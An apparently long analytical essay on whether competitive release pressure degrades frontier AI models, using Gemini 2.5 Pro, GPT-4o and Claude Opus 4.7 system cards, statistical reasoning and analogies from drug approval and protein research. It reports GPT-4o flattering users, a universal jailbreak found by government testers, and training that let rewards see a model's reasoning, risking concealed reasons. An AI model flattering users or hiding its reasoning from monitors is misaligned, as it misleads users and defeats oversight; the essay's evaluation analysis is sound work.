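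Some users complained of losses that barely showed up in Google's tests. On *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user cited a public test of how well models remember long works of fiction. The March version had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens, and the May version did much worse. Another developer said that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. If so, Google's claim that the price had stayed the same is incomplete, because it leaves out the extra time and reasoning tokens. These losses look more like side effects than a deliberate trade-off for better websites.

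The people posting on the forum are not a random sample of users, and they didn't all agree. One thought the writing had improved and that the model followed instructions properly. In Google's internal test of following instructions while remaining safe, the May version improved on the older Gemini 1.5 Pro by 10.9%, compared with 4.3% for the March version. That test may have measured something different from what the unhappy developers needed. Others on the thread suspected Google of cutting its costs, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what each version costs to run.

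Google admitted moving the date, which could suggest haste. McKay also notes in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a Major Surprise Upgrade for Developers* that news of OpenAI buying the coding company Windsurf had broken that same day, and that Google seemed eager to show its own progress before the conference. The Windsurf news probably did not set the date, because a company can hardly prepare a launch in a few hours, but Google may still have been responding to competition in coding more generally.

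The earlier date probably didn't cause the losses. Google had planned to release "this update" at I/O, and it wrote in June that it had shown the May version there. On the original schedule, customers would probably have received much the same model two weeks later. Google might have used those weeks for improvements, but the version that resolved many of the complaints came out in early June, about two weeks after I/O. The early release may even have led Google to fix the model sooner, because users started reporting faults sooner. After I/O, a Google employee wrote in *Massive Regression*, another thread on the developer forum, that the company had seen "lots of reports" of the May version being worse at certain tasks and was working on improvements.

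The limited safety testing could also be mistaken for corner-cutting, especially alongside an early launch, but it was consistent with Google's plan. Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the May version and didn't rerun its frontier-safety tests for chemical and biological risks, AI research or deception. Its framework called for full tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, with warning thresholds set low enough to cover models released in between. It is fair to question whether that margin was wide enough.

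Late documentation did not indicate a worse model either. Google published the model card for the March version three weeks after releasing it. Fortune reported that the delay led AI governance experts to accuse the company of breaking its commitments, an accusation Google called inaccurate. The unhappy developers nevertheless wanted the March version back.

The June update beat May on all nine tests in the table with a June score, so on those tests it dominates May. This doesn't show that May's losses bought nothing, because the June version didn't exist on May 6. June also failed to dominate March, since it was still slightly worse on Vibe-Eval and Global MMLU Lite. (LLM Stats collects results from elsewhere, so different test settings might explain gaps that small.)

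The developers' best complaint was about losing access to the March version. Google redirected requests that specified the March version by its date to the May one. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, presented this as a convenience, because customers would get the improved model without changing anything. Offering both versions would have helped customers who preferred March without making the others worse off. Google would have had to pay to run both, but developers on the forum found that the March version was still available through Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses.

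The switch also made the regression harder to study. On the fiction test, the version labeled March now scored almost the same as May because requests for both went to the same model. An outsider could have concluded from the label that nothing had changed. Another entry, for an experimental version that Google hadn't redirected, still showed March's higher score.

### Adding up the signs

Outsiders often have several weak signs and no direct evidence, but they can combine the signs using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds that haste caused the loss, estimated before looking at the signs, then multiply those odds by a factor for each sign. The factor is 3 if the sign occurs three times as often when haste caused the loss as when something else did.

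Suppose an outsider thinks Larch 4's loss is equally likely to have come from haste or another cause. Larch launched just after a rival, which favours haste by 2 to 1. No release gate measured the behaviour that got worse, which favours haste by 3 to 1, and Larch overruled its testers' warnings, which favours it by another 3 to 1. If the signs are independent, the odds of haste are 2 × 3 × 3, or 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

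But the signs probably aren't independent. If Larch has no test for a behaviour, its testers can only report an impression, and managers find an impression easier to overrule than a number. So the missing test makes managers more likely to overrule warnings, whether or not Larch is in a hurry. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-4o.

Suppose each of these two signs occurs in 60% of losses caused by haste and 20% of other losses, which gives the 3 to 1 ratio. Suppose also that, among losses that no gate measured, the developer overruled warnings in 75% of those caused by haste and 50% of the others. Once the outsider knows the gate was missing, the overruled warnings favour haste by only 1.5 to 1, and the total falls to 9 to 1.

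In the extreme case, a missing gate always comes with overruled warnings, so finding the warnings as well adds no evidence of haste. If both signs also occurred only after a rival's launch, perhaps because developers make their biggest changes in the busiest months, the launch would add no further evidence either.

| How the signs relate | Calculation | Odds of haste | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
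| All three are independent | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| The missing gate partly explains the overruled warnings | 2 × 3 × 1.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The missing gate fully explains them | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Those two signs always come together, and only after a rival's launch | 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The starting odds matter at least as much. If haste causes only one regression in ten, the outsider should start at odds of 1 to 9. Three independent signs then raise the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With the 6 to 1 ratio from the table's third row, the probability is only 40%, so haste would still be less likely than not. Nobody has good data on the share of regressions that haste causes, which is a reason to distrust any precise answer.

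The calculation should also include evidence against haste. Suppose Larch gave a full account of the loss at launch, and developers do this a third as often when they rush a release as when they don't. The odds of haste would then fall from 6:1 to 2:1. A critic who looks only for signs of haste can make almost any release look hurried, and a developer who lists only the gains can make the opposite mistake.

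### Why a quick repair is weak evidence

A developer that can fix a fault in two weeks may need much longer to find it. The common argument that it should have delayed the launch by two weeks assumes that it already knew what to fix. For the flattering update to GPT-4o, two more weeks of private testing wouldn't have matched two days of use by ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

Suppose a quick repair that makes nothing else worse follows 60% of losses caused by haste, 60% of unnoticed side effects and 10% of deliberate trade-offs. If losses not caused by haste are split evenly between side effects and trade-offs, 35% of them get such a repair. The repair is then about 1.7 times as likely if haste caused the loss as if it didn't. If an outsider has already ruled out a trade-off, the repair is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence of haste.

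A rollback is even weaker evidence, because restoring the old version doesn't show that the developer could have kept the update's improvements without the fault. When OpenAI restored GG, it lost whatever HH had improved, and some of the flattery remained. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released that August, was less validating.

A fix can also have a drawback that takes months to appear. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An outsider who checked only the safety improvements in August would have thought OpenAI had fixed the problem without any drawback.

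When developers release a new version every month, a quick repair may just be the next planned update. A repair that already existed on launch day, or that the developer had scheduled and then dropped, is much better evidence of haste.

### Records that would settle the cause

The strongest record would link a specific loss to a specific change of plan. For example, a March 1 entry in Larch's fault tracker might describe the missing medical warnings and give an estimate of four days for the repair. In a message on March 3, Larch might then postpone the repair so that it could launch before a rival. Together, these records would show that Larch knew about the fault and had a way to fix it, but put off the repair because of the launch date.

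A trade-off would instead leave records from before launch in which Larch's staff compared the available checkpoints on the same measures, listed the loss and gave a reason for accepting it. If the loss was a side effect, neither the list of planned tests nor the testers' notes would mention medical warnings. A missing note is weaker evidence than a written one, since staff don't record every conversation.

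Records like these can outweigh a long list of public signs. Suppose investigators would find a note postponing a known repair in 20% of regressions caused by haste and in 0.4% of other regressions. Such a note would be 50 times as likely to turn up when haste was the cause. Even if haste causes only one regression in ten, finding the note would raise the probability that haste caused this one from 10% to about 85%.

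Messages from before GPT-4o's launch would be better evidence than either of OpenAI's later accounts. The most useful would be the Slack discussion and whatever parts of it the decision-makers read.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most useful record would be Google's comparison of its candidate versions before May 6. If one of them matched the May version in coding and the March version on everything else, Google could have improved coding without lowering the other scores. For Llama 4, it would help to know when Meta gave hosting companies the weights and how much time it had originally planned to give them.

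## Whether pressure lowers quality across many releases

A single case can show that a developer hurried or that a model got worse, but not that release pressure generally lowers the quality of frontier models. Testing that claim requires comparing how often models regress when their developers are under pressure with how often they regress otherwise.

### Why the known cases don't give a rate

Nobody keeps a record of release pressure. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a paper on what happens when an AI developer publishes evidence of danger, acknowledges that public records can't establish whether a disclosure by Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule. Developers clearly watch each other. The paper cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough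 elsewhere. But that example concerns when a research project started, so it doesn't show that developers release models sooner because of their rivals.

Even with such a record, cause and effect could run the wrong way. If Larch 4 is disappointing and Larch's staff think more training won't help, Larch may ship it quickly and move its computers to Larch 5. Quick releases would then tend to be weak even if haste did no harm. (The opposite can happen too, when a model turns out well early and ships early for that reason.)

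Bad launches also draw the most attention. Suppose developers make 200 releases, half of them hurried, and 20 in each half regress, so hurrying makes no difference. Journalists look into the schedules of 15 of the 20 hurried releases that regressed but only eight of the 80 that didn't, so the public knows of 23 hurried releases. Of those, 15 (65%) regressed, compared with 25 (14%) of the other 177. Hurrying would therefore appear to more than quadruple the risk of a regression.

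### How fast models come out

The pace of releases is much easier to measure than pressure. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship text and reasoning models of seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | about 8 days (181 days divided by 23) |

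The gap between releases depends heavily on which models count. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by only four companies between June 2018 and May 2026, an average of one every eight days, even though flagship models were rare in some of those years.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, built this dataset to find out why some models reach Europe late. It found that 11% of releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% did so in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready. The dataset shows that researchers can assign likely causes to dozens of release decisions from public sources, but it doesn't record whether developers were in a hurry or whether their models were good. Attributing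 releases to haste would be harder, because few people can see that a launch has been brought forward, whereas a model's absence from Europe is public.

The gaps between releases can shrink because there are more developers, even if none of them is hurrying. If five companies each release a model every 20 weeks, a new model appears every four weeks on average. With ten such companies, one appears every two weeks, although no company has changed its schedule. Segreto's 24 releases in 2025 work out at one every 15 weeks for each developer, compared with one every 14 days across all of them.

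Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows how crowded the field has become. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all launched models within eight days of each other. Six developers then had a model scoring above 50 on the company's Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. (Part of that increase would have happened anyway, because the threshold stays at 50 while models improve.)

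Developers can also divide the same progress into smaller updates. OpenAI seems to have done this, judging by the dates and scores that Epoch AI has published for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| OpenAI's main reasoning models | Updates | Average gap | Average gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 2 | 117 days | 3.7 points | 11.5 points |
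| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2025 to July 2026) | 6 | 56 days | 1.8 points | 12.0 points |

The updates came twice as often and were half as big, while progress per year hardly changed. The choice of models affects these averages, and each score has a margin of error of two or three points. But the pattern is what one would expect if OpenAI had simply started releasing its work in smaller pieces.

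### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers in other fields have studied whether time pressure lowers quality. Drug approval is the most obvious comparison, because a regulator has to decide whether a product is ready and a mistake can hurt people.

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new drugs without time limits. That year, Congress introduced deadlines, along with fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. The deadline is six months for drugs that meet an urgent need and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked approvals made shortly before these deadlines to later safety problems, and FDA officials disputed their work.

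In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the subject with a longer run of data and found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines. The drugs approved at that point had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested this may be because officials near a deadline give too little attention to the last stage of a review, when they settle a drug's label and decide how to manage its risks.

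The drugs themselves could explain the link. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to come close to the deadline, and it would probably have caused more problems whatever the deadline was. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this in supplementary analyses by matching similar drugs. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study had left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. They found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected the data and included plausible confounders. Nardinelli had been on the FDA's side of the 2008 dispute, so he was not neutral, but that doesn't affect whether the objection is correct.

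*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) avoids part of this difficulty by looking at informal deadlines. Around the world, regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) puts December's share at about 20% of all approvals, compared with 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and the association was strongest for the drugs regulators had rushed most.

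This is better evidence than the disputed evidence on the FDA's formal deadlines, because the approach of Christmas doesn't make a drug more dangerous. The drugs approved before the holidays could still be riskier to begin with, since officials choose which files to finish by then and may choose doubtful ones that have been on their desks for months.

An AI version could use dates that developers set long before they know how a model will turn out, such as the date of an annual conference. Researchers would compare models launched just before these dates with those launched at other times. They would also need a record of what happened after each launch. Doctors and drug companies report side effects in a standard form, but collections of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports, so they would over-represent launches that had already attracted attention.

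### Races to solve protein structures

The most convincing of these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist who spends longer on a structure does better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would finish those projects fastest and to the lowest standard.

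Testing this required separate, comparable projects, a way to tell who was competing with whom, an estimate of each project's promise before work began, and an objective measure of how well the work was done. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, provides all four. It groups identical proteins and records dates, which show which teams were racing. It also scores each structure on how well it was determined, for example on how fine a detail the experiment could detect, and researchers can't manipulate that measure. To estimate promise, Hill and Stein used facts that scientists could know in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other papers would cite the structure.

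They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 4 percentage points more likely to attract a race, an increase of 60%. They were also finished more than two months faster, and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

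Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity hardly changed the results, but no adjustment can cover everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, government-funded teams that solve a wide variety of structures. These scientists care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the lower quality, these groups should have shown the same pattern, but quality fell more steeply with promise among the scientists who were racing to publish.

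Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they had strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The earlier race experiment with paid players couldn't test this, because every player had a rival. Researchers may not do in the laboratory what they say in a survey, but here their answers agree with the data from real projects.

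Most of the lost quality eventually came back, because later teams solved the same structures again. This was expensive, since improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, and the range is wider under other cost assumptions. Rushing AI models may be expensive in the same way, if repairing a model in a later version costs the developer more than getting it right the first time.

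The comparison group would be the hardest part to copy. Researchers would need developers that build similar models without caring who launches first. Universities and public institutes come closest, but they don't have the money to train frontier models, so any difference in quality could come from their smaller budgets.

### Firefox's faster releases

In 2011, Mozilla began releasing major versions of its Firefox browser every six weeks instead of about once a year, partly to compete with Google Chrome. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared versions from before and after the switch, using crash reports that Firefox sends automatically from users' computers.

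| Measure | Yearly versions | Six-week versions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported after release, per day | Similar | Similar | 0.3 |
| Crashes per day | Similar | Similar | 0.73 |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds | 0.000006 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the release schedule made no difference. The rapid versions crashed much sooner after starting, but not measurably more often. Mozilla's developers also fixed bugs faster under the new schedule, although they fixed a smaller proportion and passed the harder ones on to later versions. (The large *p*-values don't prove that the two kinds of version were equally good, because the study had only a few dozen versions to compare.)

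The 300-second difference may not come from the release schedule. Khomh and colleagues sent their findings to six Mozilla employees, and two replied. One pointed out that when Mozilla switched to rapid releases after Firefox 4, it also started several big projects, including work on memory use and speed. The other suspected that the faster schedule was partly responsible, because it involved merging code from many separate branches. Comparing one product before and after a single change isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

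Mozilla also released often without hurrying each version. Each one spent six weeks in each of three test channels, so it took at least 18 weeks to reach the public, and four versions were moving through the system at any time. The number of users rose about tenfold at each stage, from 100,000 to more than 100 million. A feature that wasn't ready could wait for the next version six weeks later, which gave developers less reason to rush it than when the next version was a year away. Khomh and colleagues tested the effect of releasing more often, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of releasing before the work is done.

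For AI, this method would need a developer that changed its schedule at a known date and kept everything else the same. It would also need a continuous measure of failure, as Firefox has in its crash reports. That measure could be how often users reject an answer or abandon a task. Developers have such data but don't publish it for every version.

### The nearest study of AI models

No one seems to have published a study of whether release pressure makes frontier models worse. Most research on the AI race consists of mathematical models, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces to work on patent races from around 1980. Economists have assembled dated lists of releases, but for other purposes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), for example, studies how financial markets reacted to 47 launches.

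The closest attempt concerns much smaller projects. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied Hill and Stein's approach to Hugging Face, where thousands of people adapt published models and upload their own versions. They studied 66,935 of these derivatives, built on 805 base models that had come out in 2024, and used the number of likes on the site as their measure of quality. Their equation was:

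quality = α + β₁ × maturation + β₂ × competition + β₃ × the derivative's downloads + β₄ × the base model's downloads + error

Maturation is the number of days between the base model's release and the derivative's. Competition is the number of derivatives of the same base model released in the same week. Liu and colleagues took the logarithm of every variable except maturation.

A derivative released 90 days later received an estimated 9% or so fewer likes (β₁ = −0.0011), and one with twice as many competitors in the same week received about 4.5% fewer (β₂ = −0.0665). Both results were statistically significant.

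Neither shows that haste lowers quality. If developers made better models by taking longer, and likes measured quality, later derivatives should have received more likes. They received fewer, which suggests that releasing early attracts more likes on the site. That gives developers a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show how hurrying affects the model. Liu and colleagues also counted all likes on the same day in February 2026, so the early derivatives had more time to collect them. They acknowledge that likes are not a technical benchmark or a safety test, and suggest using benchmarks and safety tests in future.

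### Designing the missing study

No study yet covers every flagship release over several years and records, for each one, whether the model regressed and whether its developer had been under pressure.

The researchers need a threshold for counting a release as a regression. Xu and Wu found reliable losses in all nine of their comparisons between GPT models, so if any loss counts, almost every release regresses. The researchers could choose ten tests in advance, run both models in the same harness, and count a release as a regression if they confirm a fall of at least five points on any test. They could also count releases that the developer soon withdrew. An overall index would be too coarse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index in March 2025 and 143.0 in May, but the margins of error overlap, and an index like this would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery of users. Whoever runs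 the tests should not know which releases were under pressure.

A simple measure of pressure is whether a rival launched a model in the previous two weeks. One advantage is that a developer doesn't control its rivals' launches. But the results depend almost entirely on which launches count. The table uses three definitions of a rival launch for 14 of the larger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between February and July 2026, from GPT-5.3 Codex to Claude Opus 5. The release dates are from Epoch AI.

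| What counts as pressure | Releases under pressure |
|---|---|
| Any other developer launched a model in the previous 14 days | 14 of 14 |
| One of the other two companies launched one of these 14 models | 8 of 14 |
| Another developer set a new top score on Epoch AI's index | 2 of 14 |

The loosest definition leaves no comparison group, and the strictest counts almost no releases as under pressure. The middle one works better but misses GPT-5.2, the best-documented case of a launch moved forward by competition. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, so the researchers should also try windows of four and six weeks. They should announce their main definition before they see any results, so that they can't keep trying definitions until one gives the answer they want.

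They would then estimate how pressure changes the chance of a regression, while holding other differences between releases constant:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bR* + *cS* + *dT*

Here *p* is the probability that a release regresses, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each developer has its own starting level *a*, because some may be more careless than others or publish more about their faults. *R* is 1 if a rival launched in the previous two weeks and 0 if not. *S* is the size of the update, and *T* is the year of release, with a separate effect for each year. The year matters because rivals' launches have become more frequent over time and testing methods have changed.

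The number of interest is *b*, the natural logarithm of the factor by which pressure multiplies the odds of a regression. If pressure raises the regression rate from 20% to 35%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.54, a factor of 2.15, and *b* is about 0.77. If pressure has no effect, *b* is zero.

The size of an update is hard to control for. Big updates change more behaviour and may cause more regressions, so leaving size out could be misleading. But a rushed developer may ship a smaller update than it planned, and a model that turned out badly will show a smaller gain in benchmark scores. Controlling for that gain would hide part of the harm from release pressure. A safer control is something the developer settled long before launch, such as whether the new model came from a new pretraining run.

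A useful check is to repeat the analysis with rivals' launches in the two weeks *after* each release. A later launch can't have hurried the developer unless the developer expected it. If later launches predict regressions just as well as earlier ones, the cause is probably something that affects the whole industry at once, such as a busy season or a new training method.

### How many releases it would take

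Suppose that 20% of releases regress without pressure and 35% with it. Both rates are assumptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the researchers need *n* releases in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.20, *p*₂ = 0.35 and their average *m* = 0.275, the two terms inside the square brackets are about 1.24 and 0.52. The square of their sum is about 3.10, and dividing by 0.15² gives 138. The study therefore needs 138 releases in each group, or 276 in total.

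Segreto counted 67 flagship releases between March 2023 and June 2026. With those releases split evenly into two groups, the study would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the difference. It could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to 52%. At the pace of early 2026, developers would take six years to release 276 flagship models.

Several complications push the number up:

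- If only one release in seven is under pressure, as under the strictest definition above, the study needs about 530 releases.
- If the tests catch 80% of real regressions and wrongly flag 10% of sound releases, the measured rates become 24% and 34.5%. The study then needs 294 releases in each group.
- If only early withdrawals count, and these rise from 2% to 4%, it needs more than 1,100 in each group.

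Many of GovAI's 375 releases are not independent, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on the same day in April 2025, under the same pressure, and a single training mistake could affect all three. If releases came in groups of three and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the 375 would provide about as much information as 188 independent releases. Researchers also couldn't retest many of the older models, because the developers have retired them.

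Developers could answer part of the question much sooner if, for each release, they kept the version they would have shipped two weeks earlier and ran both through the same tests. Differences between developers and updates would matter much less because each model would be compared with its own earlier version. If the later version is better in 70% of cases, about 47 releases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly a year of flagship models at the pace of early 2026. The results would show how much two more weeks of work usually improve a model, but not how often competition leads developers to release two weeks sooner.

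## How outsiders judge whether a model is ready

When a new model comes out, customers and governments have to judge it from what outsiders saw before the launch and what the developer publishes with it, because they can't wait for a study of hundreds of releases.

### What each kind of outsider sees

Early-access testers are customers, programmers and writers who get a model days or weeks before the public. They use it for real work, so they notice faults that benchmarks miss, as Browne and Shumer did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the developer chooses them, and those who hope to get the next model early have a reason to review this one favorably. Few of them look for dangerous abilities, and they may be testing an earlier checkpoint than the one released.

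Specialist evaluators such as METR look for particular dangers, usually by agreement with the developer. They sometimes get internal documents and versions without safeguards, which customers never see. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the evaluator had enough time and access to find a problem. Evaluators can also miss problems outside the dangers they agreed to study, including ordinary product faults.

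Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. They can draw on what security agencies know about real attacks. But developers give them access voluntarily and can usually launch without their approval.

AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how a good test can leave open whether a model is ready for release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. It said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified, but AISI couldn't properly test that version.

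Retesting takes time too. Suppose expert testers find new jailbreaks at random, one every six hours on average, and the repair blocks only the one they have already found. In another six hours of testing, they would have a 37% chance of finding nothing and might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. With 24 hours of testing, the chance of finding nothing would be about 2%.

Public benchmark groups usually start testing a model when it goes on sale. They test many developers' models the same way, so their comparisons are fairer than most, but their results can take weeks. For example, Gray Swan's ranking of models on cheating came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2.

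Broad scores can also hide large changes. On Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, that model scores 157 on the Capabilities Index, one point above Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's own results, the new model solved 87.6% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8%, but its score fell from 91.9% to 59.2% on a test of finding the right one of eight similar items in a very long text.

### Reading the Claude Opus 4.7 system card

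Most outsiders rely mainly on the developer's system card. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected organisations. The Opus 4.7 card is 232 pages long, and some readers thought Anthropic had prepared it in a hurry.

Outsiders first need to know which version of the model was tested. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of the card, states that most results come from the final version with its safeguards. The biology and chemistry experts, whose work takes longer, tested an earlier checkpoint without safeguards. Anthropic chose that checkpoint using automated test results and what its staff knew about how the checkpoints differed. To avoid understating the model's abilities, the company also ran the automated biology tests on several checkpoints and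 reported the highest scores. This offers some protection if the model changes late in development, but it doesn't replace expert testing of the final version.

Next, the reader can look for tests that the developer skipped or reduced:

| Test | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of how much the model helps people with biological or chemical tasks | Left them out | None |
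| One internal set of AI-research tasks | Did not run it | None |
| Staff survey about replacing a junior researcher | Used the results for Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 was less capable |
| Cybench, a set of hacking problems | Ran 35 of the 40 | Limits of its test infrastructure |
| Stress test on suicide and self-harm | Stopped running it | Recent models scored close to 100% |

Opus 4.7 was not tested on the internal set of AI-research tasks, but this may matter less than it seems, because it would probably have passed the 0.6 mark that Anthropic had set. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.612 and Mythos Preview 0.65, and Opus 4.7 fell between those two models on the other research tasks in the same group.

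When assessing Opus 4.7, Anthropic often relied on its earlier assessment of Mythos, because a weaker model should stay below a danger threshold if a stronger one does. This is a reasonable way to save time, but Opus 4.7 wasn't weaker at everything. It did better than any model Anthropic had tested at getting past the safety screening that DNA manufacturers use, although it succeeded for only eight of ten pathogens. Opus 4.7 was also available to the public, so more people used it, and in more situations, than Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged this and assessed two further risks, that the model might sabotage research at other AI developers or distort decisions in governments.

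Results near or above a threshold deserve a close look. Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The company already planned to apply its strong biological safeguards, so these scores did not block the release. The model also passed a mark equal to 40 hours of human work on two of three AI-research tasks, but those results weren't decisive either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risk, talked to staff, watched their work and judged that the model was far from replacing senior researchers. That judgment may be a better guide than a test that has become too easy for models, but outsiders can't check it.

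The wording of a threshold can change as well. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people make new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and many other models already crossed it, because they make such people more productive in general. It said this wasn't the danger it had in mind and that it might revise the policy. The explanation is plausible, but when a developer rewords a standard its models literally meet, readers have to trust its account of what the standard was for.

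Developers can also revise old scores. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known security flaws, then raised the score to 0.74 after improving its harness. Opus 4.7 scored 0.73, which is six points above the Opus 4.6 score in an earlier card and one point below the corrected score.

AISI, an outside tester, tried Opus 4.7 on a simulated company network that Mythos had completely taken over in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.7 never did, and its best attempt covered steps that would take a human expert about five hours, out of more than ten for the whole attack. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't give the number of days AISI had or the number of attempts Opus 4.7 made. If it made ten, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. AISI called its results a lower bound on what the model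 could do.

(Opus 4.6 got further than Opus 4.7 on this network. That is not a sign of haste, because Anthropic had tried to reduce the new model's hacking abilities during training.)

Finally, outsiders can check a model's known faults and why the developer released it with them. Opus 4.7 gave unsuitable answers to 22% of harmful requests about illegal and controlled drugs, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. It often gave too much detail about using drugs more safely. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the model "modestly weaker" in this area, which understates the change because the failure rate had more than quadrupled.

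Anthropic cut the rate to 11% on its own website by adding instructions at the start of every conversation. Companies that use the API must write their own instructions, so their customers may not get the same protection. Anthropic explained how it had reduced the fault, but not why it launched before fixing the model itself. Outsiders can therefore tell that the company knew about the fault, but not whether it lacked time for a better fix.

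### What several cards show together

Readers can find some problems only by comparing system cards. In 7.8% of Opus 4.7's training episodes, a technical error let the reward system see the model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out its real reasons.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, found the same error in Anthropic's reports on Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and two other cases in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier mistake. Repeated errors of this kind suggest a missing check rather than bad luck or haste.

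A card is worth rereading after launch because the developer may correct it. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anyone comparing the later card with the uncorrected summary of the earlier one would have seen "low" in both and missed the increase.

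### Did Anthropic rush Opus 4.7?

The suspicion of haste comes mainly from an unusual review by Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model a nearly finished draft of the card's alignment chapter and access to relevant staff discussions on Slack, and asked it to look for misrepresentations or omissions. Anthropic printed the reply in full, and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes the main parts. Mythos wrote that the chapter was a fair summary, though some of its headline points were "milder" than the details, and that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure".

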